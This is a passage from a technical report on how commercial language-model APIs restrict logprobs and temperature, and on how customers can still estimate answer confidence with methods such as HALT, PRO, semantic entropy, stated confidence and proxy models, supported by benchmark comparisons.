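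Logprobs also became unavailable on the newer Gemini models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs, then abruptly began rejecting the same requests. The change came after February 19, 2026, when Google released the 3.1 preview. After Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on July 21, another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that neither it nor Gemini 3.1 Pro returned logprobs through Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs, but gave no reason.

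The forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it is consistent with the users' reports. Google's changelog for the Gemini API contains no entry about logprobs between December 11, 2025 and October 30, 2026, so a developer who followed only that would have had no warning.

Developers can't all go back to the older models either, because on September 18, 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party collection of release notes, also lists a December 1 notice about deprecating the 2.5 models and automatically routing requests for them. When Google did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash in October, it sent requests to that model's successor. If it does the same with the 2.5 models, an application could keep running but lose its logprobs.

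It is less clear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. The forum reply covered only the 3.X models, and Google's changelog entry for Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, 2026, doesn't mention them. The Interactions API, a new way to call Google's models that launched in December 2025, has no setting for logprobs, according to LossFunctionary's user report, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

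### Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of November 2026, Anthropic ignores requests for logprobs made this way and always leaves the logprob field in the response empty. The customer gets a normal answer and no error message, so a developer whose program doesn't check the field could miss that the confidence scores are absent.

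The page applies to all Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. It describes only the compatibility layer. For several features that the layer lacks, such as prompt caching and summaries of the model's reasoning, Anthropic refers developers to its native API. It doesn't do so for logprobs, which suggests that the native API doesn't return them either.

The evidence for xAI and DeepSeek is from 2025. Chauvin and colleagues found that xAI's models returned 8 logprobs per position, and they recorded logprobs from Grok 4 hourly between July and October. DeepSeek's own API returned logprobs for DeepSeek-V3.1 in August and September, and other companies also host DeepSeek's open models. Given what happened with Gemini, xAI's current models may no longer return what Grok 4 did. But DeepSeek's customers can run its open models themselves if an API stops returning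 logprobs.

### Hidden reasoning and prompts

OpenAI provides logprobs only for tokens in the visible message, not for hidden reasoning. In one of Microsoft's examples from November 2025, GPT-5 used 2,919 tokens to answer a question about writing a first Python API, and 1,792 of them (61%) were hidden reasoning. Logprobs for the visible message would have covered the other 1,127.

The visible tokens may also be less informative than the reasoning tokens. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that the capital of Australia is Canberra in 60% of runs and Sydney in 40%, and that the model then writes whichever city it chose with a probability of 0.99. The visible logprob is −0.01 for either city. A customer could detect the model's uncertainty by asking the question many times, but not from the logprobs of one answer. So if OpenAI allowed logprobs with reasoning on, they might be worse at detecting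 errors than the results for answers without reasoning suggest.

The chat endpoint also returns no logprobs for the prompt. Liu and colleagues computed ten of their 20 probability features from the question's tokens, so a customer can't reproduce those ten. A customer also can't use forced decoding to get the probability the model assigns to each word of a finished answer, but they can still ask for P(True).

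### The tokens outside the list

Truncation to the top $k$ tokens affects entropy most. Suppose an API lists five tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03. They add up to 0.97 and contribute 1.10 nats to the entropy (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones). The missing 0.03 could belong to a single token, since the fifth listed token is just as likely, or it could be spread over the rest of the vocabulary. If $m$ is the missing probability and $N$ is the number of unlisted tokens, their contribution lies between two limits:

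$$-m\ln m \;\le\; H_{\text{unlisted}} \;\le\; m\ln\frac{N}{m}$$

With $m = 0.03$ and a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the unlisted tokens add between 0.11 and 0.47 nats, so the total entropy is between 1.21 and 1.57 nats. Toney-Wails and Wails's method assigns all the missing probability to one extra token, which always gives the lower limit. The upper limit is unrealistic because a real model wouldn't give every unlisted token the same probability, but two positions with the same five listed probabilities can still have noticeably different entropies.

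The range grows with the missing probability. If the five listed tokens had a combined probability of 0.60, the unlisted ones could add up to 5.25 nats to the entropy. If the combined probability were 0.999, they could add at most 0.02 nats. A list of 20 tokens leaves out less probability than a list of 5, so the same entropy score can be more accurate with a provider that returns 20 tokens than with one that returns 5.

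The chosen token is sometimes missing from the list, which can happen when the model samples tokens at random and picks an unlikely one. According to OpenAI's reference, the API reports a logprob of −9999.0 for any token outside the 20 most likely. If nine tokens of an answer have logprobs of −0.1 and the tenth has this placeholder, the mean is about −1,000.

A sensible fix is to substitute the lowest logprob in the list, as Chauvin and colleagues do when a token is missing from one of their samples, because the missing token can't be more probable than the listed ones. If the least likely of the 20 listed tokens has a probability of 0.001 (a logprob of −6.9), the mean becomes −0.78. That is still slightly too high, but the missing token no longer swamps the other nine.

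### Logprobs that change between identical requests

A model's logprobs for the same text can vary between API requests, though in theory they should not. Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each possible first token fluctuated around an average. They give two explanations. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips or run on different software.

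OpenAI's "seed" setting makes random draws more repeatable, but OpenAI has deprecated it and doesn't guarantee identical results. A seed wouldn't stop the probabilities from varying, because they vary before the model draws a token. Small fluctuations probably have little effect on AUROC, since most pairs of answers will stay in the same order. They matter more to a developer who accepts answers above a fixed threshold, because an answer near the threshold can pass on one request and fail on the next. Averaging over several requests reduces the noise but costs more.

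Lasting changes are a bigger problem. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and compared each day's average logprobs with the next day's. They flagged a change when the tokens' logprobs moved by more than 1.0 on average (a factor of 2.7 in probability) and by far more than usual for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months.

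None of the 37 changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, one was on xAI's 14, and 34 affected open models. The method gives every listed token the same weight, so large movements among very unlikely tokens can trigger it even if the model's answers hardly change. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Still, a developer who had calibrated a confidence score on one of the affected endpoints would have had reason to recheck it, and would have struggled to find out what had changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

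Some companies have also restricted temperature, a setting that uncertainty methods often use. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and researchers set it to get the model's most likely answer or a particular degree of variety among samples. OpenAI tells developers to omit the setting for GPT-6.2, Google deprecated it on July 21, 2026, and Anthropic rejects values below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. Customers can still ask the same question several times, but they may not be able to reproduce a published method exactly.

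### Why providers restrict logprobs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft state their restrictions in the pages above without explaining them. The only explanation is in the reply to LossFunctionary's question about Google's Interactions API. Its writer, apparently a Google employee, said that Google had simplified the interface by removing alternative answers, so that developers get the single best one. This is a reason to return one answer instead of several, but it doesn't explain why that answer can't come with logprobs.

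Other explanations are inferences. One is that logprobs reveal too much about the model. Chauvin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues and by Finlayson and colleagues showing that API outputs can leak details that a model's owner keeps secret. They also cite a 2023 method for recovering a prompt from logprobs, which would concern businesses with confidential instructions in their prompts. A company might also want to make it harder for competitors to train a model on its outputs, since a list of 20 probabilities provides more training information than one chosen token.

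OpenAI returns logprobs for GPT-5.2 only when reasoning is turned off. Protecting the hidden reasoning is a more plausible motive for this rule than general secrecy about the model, because the rule still lets anyone get the model's logprobs. The probabilities of the visible answer could contain clues to the hidden reasoning, and Microsoft warns customers that trying to extract that reasoning by unapproved means may violate its acceptable use policy. OpenAI may also have decided that logprobs produced after long reasoning would mislead customers about the model's confidence.

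Technical limits are unlikely to be the main obstacle to returning logprobs from reasoning models. In 2025, the hosting company Crusoe returned them from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Returning logprobs may still add to a provider's costs, which could explain the daily limit that one Gemini user reported.

A provider can read all of its own model's hidden states and could train a probe on them that would add almost no computation per answer. It could return a single confidence score, which would reveal far less about the model than 20 logprobs for every token. OpenAI's chat endpoint can already return moderation scores, which rate whether an answer contains harmful content, but its reference lists no score for whether the answer is likely to be correct.

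## Experiments with methods that work without hidden states

Customers who want a confidence score have to build one from the text and, where the API returns them, the logprobs. Two recent methods try to get more information from logprobs than an average or a minimum gives. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small network on the logprobs of every token in an answer. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) combines the probabilities of several complete answers into a score called PRO. The table groups these and other methods by what they need from the model that wrote the answer.

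| Needed from the answering model | Methods | Usable through a commercial API? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Linear probe, SAPLMA, semantic entropy probe, Mahalanobis distance, EigenScore | No |
| Raw logits or the complete distribution | LogTokU, exact entropy | No |
| Top-k logprobs of one answer | Mean or minimum logprob, top-two margin, approximate entropy, HALT | With some models |
| Logprobs of the reply to a follow-up question | P(True) | With some models |
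| Logprobs of several answers | PRO, original semantic entropy | With some models |
| Text of several answers | Discrete semantic entropy, text encoders | Yes |
| Text of one answer | Stated confidence, hedging language, proxy models | Yes |

### Logprobs as a time series

A mean logprob hides where in the answer the model was unsure. Three doubtful tokens in a row, in the middle of a date, can give the same mean as three doubtful tokens scattered over filler words. HALT keeps the order. For each token, its network receives the logprobs of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, plus five numbers computed from them:

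- the average of the 20 logprobs
- the chosen token's rank
- the entropy of the 20 tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1
- the same entropy without the chosen token
- the change since the previous token in how evenly the probability is split between the chosen token and its strongest rival.

The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. HALT runs it over the answer in both directions, averages its outputs at the 15% of positions where they are largest, and converts the result into a probability that the answer contains an error. The detector has about 5 million parameters.

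Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses from existing datasets, covering chat, summaries, question answering and descriptions of data tables. They tested it on these four kinds of task and six others, including mathematics and code. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faulty and sound responses. HALT scored 0.670 with logprobs from Llama 3.1 8B, while the best classifier given only summary statistics of the logprobs scored 0.430.

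Providers return different numbers of logprobs per token, and HALT scored higher with more of them: 0.593 with one, 0.635 with five, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with 20. A customer who gets five would therefore have a little over half of the benefit of going from one to 20.

The gap between HALT and simpler scores looks smaller in AUROC than in F1. F1 depends on a threshold, and Shapiro and colleagues used a single threshold for all ten kinds of task, which penalizes scores whose typical values vary between tasks. On two datasets for which they also report AUROC, HALT reached 0.613 and 0.707, while the best simple score reached 0.539 and 0.663.

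They also trained a text classifier on the same responses, to check whether logprobs contain information that the words don't. It scored 0.619, while HALT scored 0.670 using Llama's logprobs and a version using Qwen 2.5 7B's logprobs scored 0.627. The advantage of logprobs over text was clear for Llama but negligible for Qwen, although the Qwen version had less tuning.

In these tests, other systems had written the responses, and Shapiro and colleagues obtained the logprobs by forced decoding. They also tested HALT on three datasets it had not been trained on, using answers that Llama generated itself. The table compares HALT's AUROC with figures from an earlier paper for EigenScore and for two methods that sample many answers. The earlier figures may be based on different answers.

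| Method | SQuAD (questions on a passage) | CoQA (conversational questions) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other samples | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| EigenScore (hidden states) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No method did well on all three, and EigenScore's access to hidden states gave it no general advantage.

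A detector trained on one model's logprobs works poorly on another's. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version of HALT to Qwen's logprobs, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.540. In the other direction, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.51, about the level of random guessing. They say retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor. That holds for an open model, because forced decoding lets a developer reuse the 60,000 labeled responses. A customer of an API that returns logprobs only for newly generated answers would have to collect and label a new training set for each model.

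### The most likely whole answers

PRO considers alternatives to the whole answer instead of alternatives to each token. Nguyen and colleagues generate ten answers by beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the most probable ones. They discard answers whose probability is below a threshold $\alpha$, but always keep the most likely one. From the $K$ remaining probabilities, in descending order, they compute

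$$\text{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

If only one answer remains, PRO equals that answer's negative logprob. Otherwise, PRO is a lower bound on the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible answers. The bound holds because no answer outside the top $K$ is more probable than $p_K$, so each has a negative logprob of at least $-\log p_K$.

For example, Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma-7B who the sixth president of the United States was. "John Quincy Adams" came up three times with a probability of 0.455, followed by "John Adams" with 0.159. With $\alpha = 0.1$, PRO is 0.40. When they asked who played a gangster's girlfriend in the film *Black Mass*, seven answers with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.14 named four different actresses. The most likely answer was wrong, and PRO is 2.14. The top answers to the two questions have negative logprobs of 0.79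 and 1.94, which are closer together than the two PRO scores.

Part of that effect comes from duplicates, because the formula counted "John Quincy Adams" three times. If it had counted the name once, PRO would have been 1.36, higher than the plain negative logprob. In practice, PRO is also lower when a model produces the same answer repeatedly.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PRO on five open models and three sets of factual questions. Its average AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the logprob of the most likely answer and 0.618 for semantic entropy. Two thirds of the total gain over the single logprob came from Llama2-13B, where PRO's AUROC was about 0.12 higher on two datasets. The median gain across all 15 combinations of model and dataset was only 0.007. PRO also had a small advantage from labeled data, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on 100 labeled questions for each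 combination. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90, so a customer without labels would have to guess or use the paper's suggested default of 0.4.

A commercial API may not offer beam search, but a customer can apply PRO's formula to ordinary sampled answers. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, did this with 12 image-and-text models, sampling ten responses to each of 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. PRO performed about as well as the mean logprob, with an AUROC within 0.011 of the mean logprob's for every model. For GPT-4.1 mini, the only closed model, the two scores were 0.629 and 0.628.

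The logprob of the chosen option letter, a simpler score, did better. Its AUROC was 0.642 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.622 on average over the 12 models, compared with 0.587 for the mean logprob. When the position of the deciding token is known, it makes sense to use only that token's logprob.

### Semantic entropy from text alone

Semantic entropy can work without probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 article in *Nature*. The method groups sampled answers by meaning, usually by having a second model check whether two answers imply each other.

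Suppose five samples for the question about Australia are "Canberra", "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". Treating every different string as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.33, mostly because the wording varies. After grouping by meaning, four samples are in one group and one is in the other:

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.50$$

This is the discrete form, which uses only each group's share of the samples. The original form adds up the probabilities of the different strings in each group. If the three ways of saying Canberra have sequence probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and "Sydney" has 0.25, the totals are 0.50 and 0.25. They become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to sum to 1, and the entropy is 0.64. A customer without access to logprobs has to use the discrete form.

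The discrete form gives only seven possible scores with five samples, because there are only seven ways to divide them into groups by size. The scores run from 0 when all the samples agree to 1.61 when all differ. Many answers will tie, and a detector can't rank those against each other. More samples give finer scores but cost more. With five samples, the customer pays for five extra answers, and the second model makes up to 20 comparisons, two for each of the ten pairs. A reasoning model also repeats its hidden reasoning for every sample.

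External text encoders can also compare samples by turning each answer into a vector. The simplest scores measure the average distance between the vectors. This requires no grouping of answers, but similar vectors don't guarantee the same meaning. Suppose four samples are "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the fifth is the same sentence with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra". If the two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, the average similarity over the ten pairs is 0.92. Five correct answers with different wording could easily have a lower average, and would then be scored as more uncertain.

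*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives some support for this concern. Across four models and three question-answering datasets, two scores based on a sentence encoder had average AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.771. Several scores that used a model to check whether answers imply or contradict each other reached about 0.78. Semantic entropy also relies on such checks but averaged only 0.761, so a good comparison of meanings doesn't help much if the method then uses it only to sort answers into a few groups.

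Fazla and colleagues tested two encoder methods on the medical images. EigenEmbed resembles EigenScore but uses vectors from an outside encoder and sums their variance over all coordinates. The Radial Dispersion Score measures how far the vectors lie from their center. Both had an average AUROC of about 0.58, even with a biomedical encoder, which worked better here than a general one. Semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.593, and the logprob of the option letter scored much higher.

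### Asking the model how sure it is

The black-box method that needs the least computation is to ask the model for its confidence along with the answer. This hardly worked in Liu and colleagues' experiments with three open models, where the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 on every task. Newer models do much better.

Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, using 500 questions per dataset and GPT-5.1 to judge whether answers were correct. Some prompts asked for one answer and a confidence. Another asked for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.62 for Canberra, 0.28 for Sydney and 0.10 for "none of the above". The table gives AUROCs averaged over TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts).

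| Method | Answers generated | All four models | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words, converted to a number | 1 | 0.698 | 0.716 |
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Stated probabilities of several candidates | 1 | 0.771 | 0.817 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.808 | 0.791 |
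| Stated probabilities of candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| SteerConf | Several | 0.826 | 0.795 |

SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that push the model to be more cautious or more confident, and checks whether the model's stated confidence stays consistent. Its average AUROC is the highest in the table, but only 0.001 above that of the averaged candidate probabilities.

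For GPT-5 mini, one response with candidate probabilities beat semantic entropy with six answers by 0.10. Averaging over five responses brought no further gain. These figures are rough because GPT-5 mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, leaving only about 25 wrong answers to detect. The methods also didn't all score the same answers, since changing the prompt changes some of them. Differences of about 0.02 therefore mean little, but the advantage of asking for alternatives is larger and also appears in the average over all four models.

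Elaborate text-only methods were not necessarily better than simple ones. One method, in which a model argues for and against an answer before scoring it, had an average AUROC of 0.721, no better than asking the model to state its confidence once. Another, in which a group of agents deliberates, reached 0.787 but cost much more. Wang and Zhang suggest that a majority of agents can persuade the others to accept a wrong answer.

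Stated confidence can still be badly calibrated. Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.64. GPT-5 mini's gap on the same dataset was 0.12. Asking models for probabilities for candidate answers reduced the average gap across all models and datasets from 0.23 to 0.14, and averaging those probabilities over five samples reduced it to 0.09.

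### Token probabilities against words

In an older but larger study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same responses. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They asked each model for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge in words if it was unsure. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read each response without the number and rated how confident it sounded. The table gives AUROCs for some of the commercial models.

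| Model | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not available | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Not available | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Both text-based scores did better than the logprob score for all four models with token probabilities. But Tao and colleagues averaged the logprobs over the entire response, so the explanation's wording influenced the score far more than the option letter did. In Fazla and colleagues' tests, the letter's logprob beat the mean by 0.035. So customers can probably get more from logprobs on multiple-choice questions than Tao and colleagues' comparison suggests.

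Tao and colleagues conclude that hedging language is the best of the three signals on average, but its lead comes largely from small models and may have little to do with hedging. For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, hedging had an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.513 for the stated number. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions, and that the second model rated such responses as uncertain. Those responses were often wrong. The second model, Llama 4 Maverick, was also given the question and would have been able to answer many of the questions correctly, so it may have rated some responses as less certain because they were wrong, despite instructions to judge only how certain they sounded. For the strongest commercial models, the stated number did about as well as hedging and requires no second model.

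They also compared these scores with agreement among ten further samples, but only for the Qwen3 family. For Qwen3-4B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.735, about the same as hedging language at 0.743. For Qwen3-32B, agreement had a much higher AUROC than hedging language, 0.817 against 0.705.

That result seems to conflict with Wang and Zhang's, where semantic entropy was one of the weaker methods. The type of error may explain the difference. Many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation or several steps of reasoning, and a model that slips may well reach a different answer on the next attempt. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, a model is more likely to repeat the same mistake. In Wang and Zhang's multiple-choice test on TruthfulQA, semantic entropy's average AUROC was only 0.692, while the best method, which has the model write an explanation for every option before comparing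 them, reached 0.858.

All these methods can also fail when the question is flawed. Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in their medical questions with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy collapsed, but the uncertainty scores barely changed, whether they came from logprobs, repeated answers or encoders. The scores on the original questions still helped predict which answers would turn wrong after the change.

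### Proxy models

A customer who can't see a commercial model's hidden states can still compute an open model's hidden states on the same text. In 2023, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar used an open model's probabilities to estimate the confidence of closed models such as GPT-4. Liu and colleagues extended the approach to hidden states. They gave a proxy model the question and the commercial model's finished answer, collected the proxy's hidden states and token probabilities, and trained a random forest on these alone to predict whether the answer was correct.

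The proxy method was tested on open models as if their internals were hidden. Gemma-7B was the proxy for judging the answers of both LLaMA models, and LLaMA2-7B was the proxy for judging Gemma's. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AUROC with the proxy and the second is the AUROC with the answering model's own hidden states and probabilities.

| Task | Gemma-7B, judged by LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B, judged by Gemma-7B | LLaMA3-8B, judged by Gemma-7B |
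|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.879 / 0.882 | 0.925 / 0.897 | 0.843 / 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.737 / 0.762 | 0.848 / 0.807 | 0.745 / 0.769 |
| WMT-14 | 0.863 / 0.855 | 0.792 / 0.779 | 0.700 / 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.765 / 0.833 | 0.732 / 0.719 | 0.766 / 0.830 |

The proxy did better in five of the 12 cases, including every task for LLaMA2-7B, and its median loss was only 0.014. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B contains more information about whether these answers are right. A proxy can detect that "Sydney" is a mistake even if the answering model was confident in it, and that model's own hidden states may contain no sign of such an error.

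For LLaMA3-8B, the proxy did worse on every task. On MMLU, where the labels are exact, its AUROC was 0.064 lower. It also did worse there than the entropy of LLaMA3's four option probabilities, which requires no training and had an AUROC of 0.791. When the weaker LLaMA2-7B judged Gemma's MMLU answers, the AUROC was 0.068 lower. In both cases, a customer with access to logprobs would have been better off using them than training a proxy.

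The weaker proxy's good results on TriviaQA and translation are less convincing, because it could predict many of those word-overlap labels from an answer's length and format.

Proxies also lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. After training on CoQA, the proxy for LLaMA3-8B had an AUROC of 0.813 on TriviaQA, down from 0.843. Semantic entropy, which requires sampling several answers, had 0.826. After training on TriviaQA, the proxy had 0.710 on CoQA, and semantic entropy had 0.684. For this model, a proxy trained on the other dataset was about as good as semantic entropy. It took less computation for each new question but, unlike semantic entropy, required a labeled training set.

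### Judging a stronger model

A commercial customer would usually want to check a model much stronger than the proxy. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether this works, because none of their models has more than 13 billion parameters. LLaMA2-13B was a better proxy than LLaMA2-7B, which suggests that the proxy's knowledge matters. But the small Gemma-2B was a better basis for judging LLaMA2-7B's answers than a forest trained on LLaMA2's own probabilities.

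HALT's main experiment was in effect also a proxy test, since open models processed responses that other systems had written. A bigger proxy didn't always score higher. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.670 and the 70-billion-parameter one 0.659, while a model with only 360 million parameters still reached 0.593. Shapiro and colleagues had tuned the settings for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the 70-billion-parameter model might do better with its own settings.

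A weak proxy can probably detect that a question is hard, or that an answer is vague or badly formed. That may be enough to sort easy questions from hard ones, which accounts for much of the success of hidden-state probes on code. The proxy is less likely to help choose between two plausible answers to a question it can't answer itself. Strong models make a larger share of their mistakes on such questions, so a proxy should become less useful as the gap between the models grows.

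The closest test of a large gap is Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2. Two small Qwen2.5 models helped correct that model's overconfidence but added little information about which of its solutions were wrong. However, both were general-purpose models, and the method used only their token probabilities. In the same paper, a model trained to grade reasoning steps was much better than token probabilities at detecting errors in smaller models' solutions.

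A proxy can also answer the question itself. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues, who compare a model's answer with one from a second model. Xue and colleagues argue that agreement among a model's own samples may have little room left to improve as a signal, and found that even a weaker second model can add useful information. Comparing the two models' answers requires no hidden states, logprobs or training, and it can catch an error that the first model repeats every time, unless the second model makes the same one.
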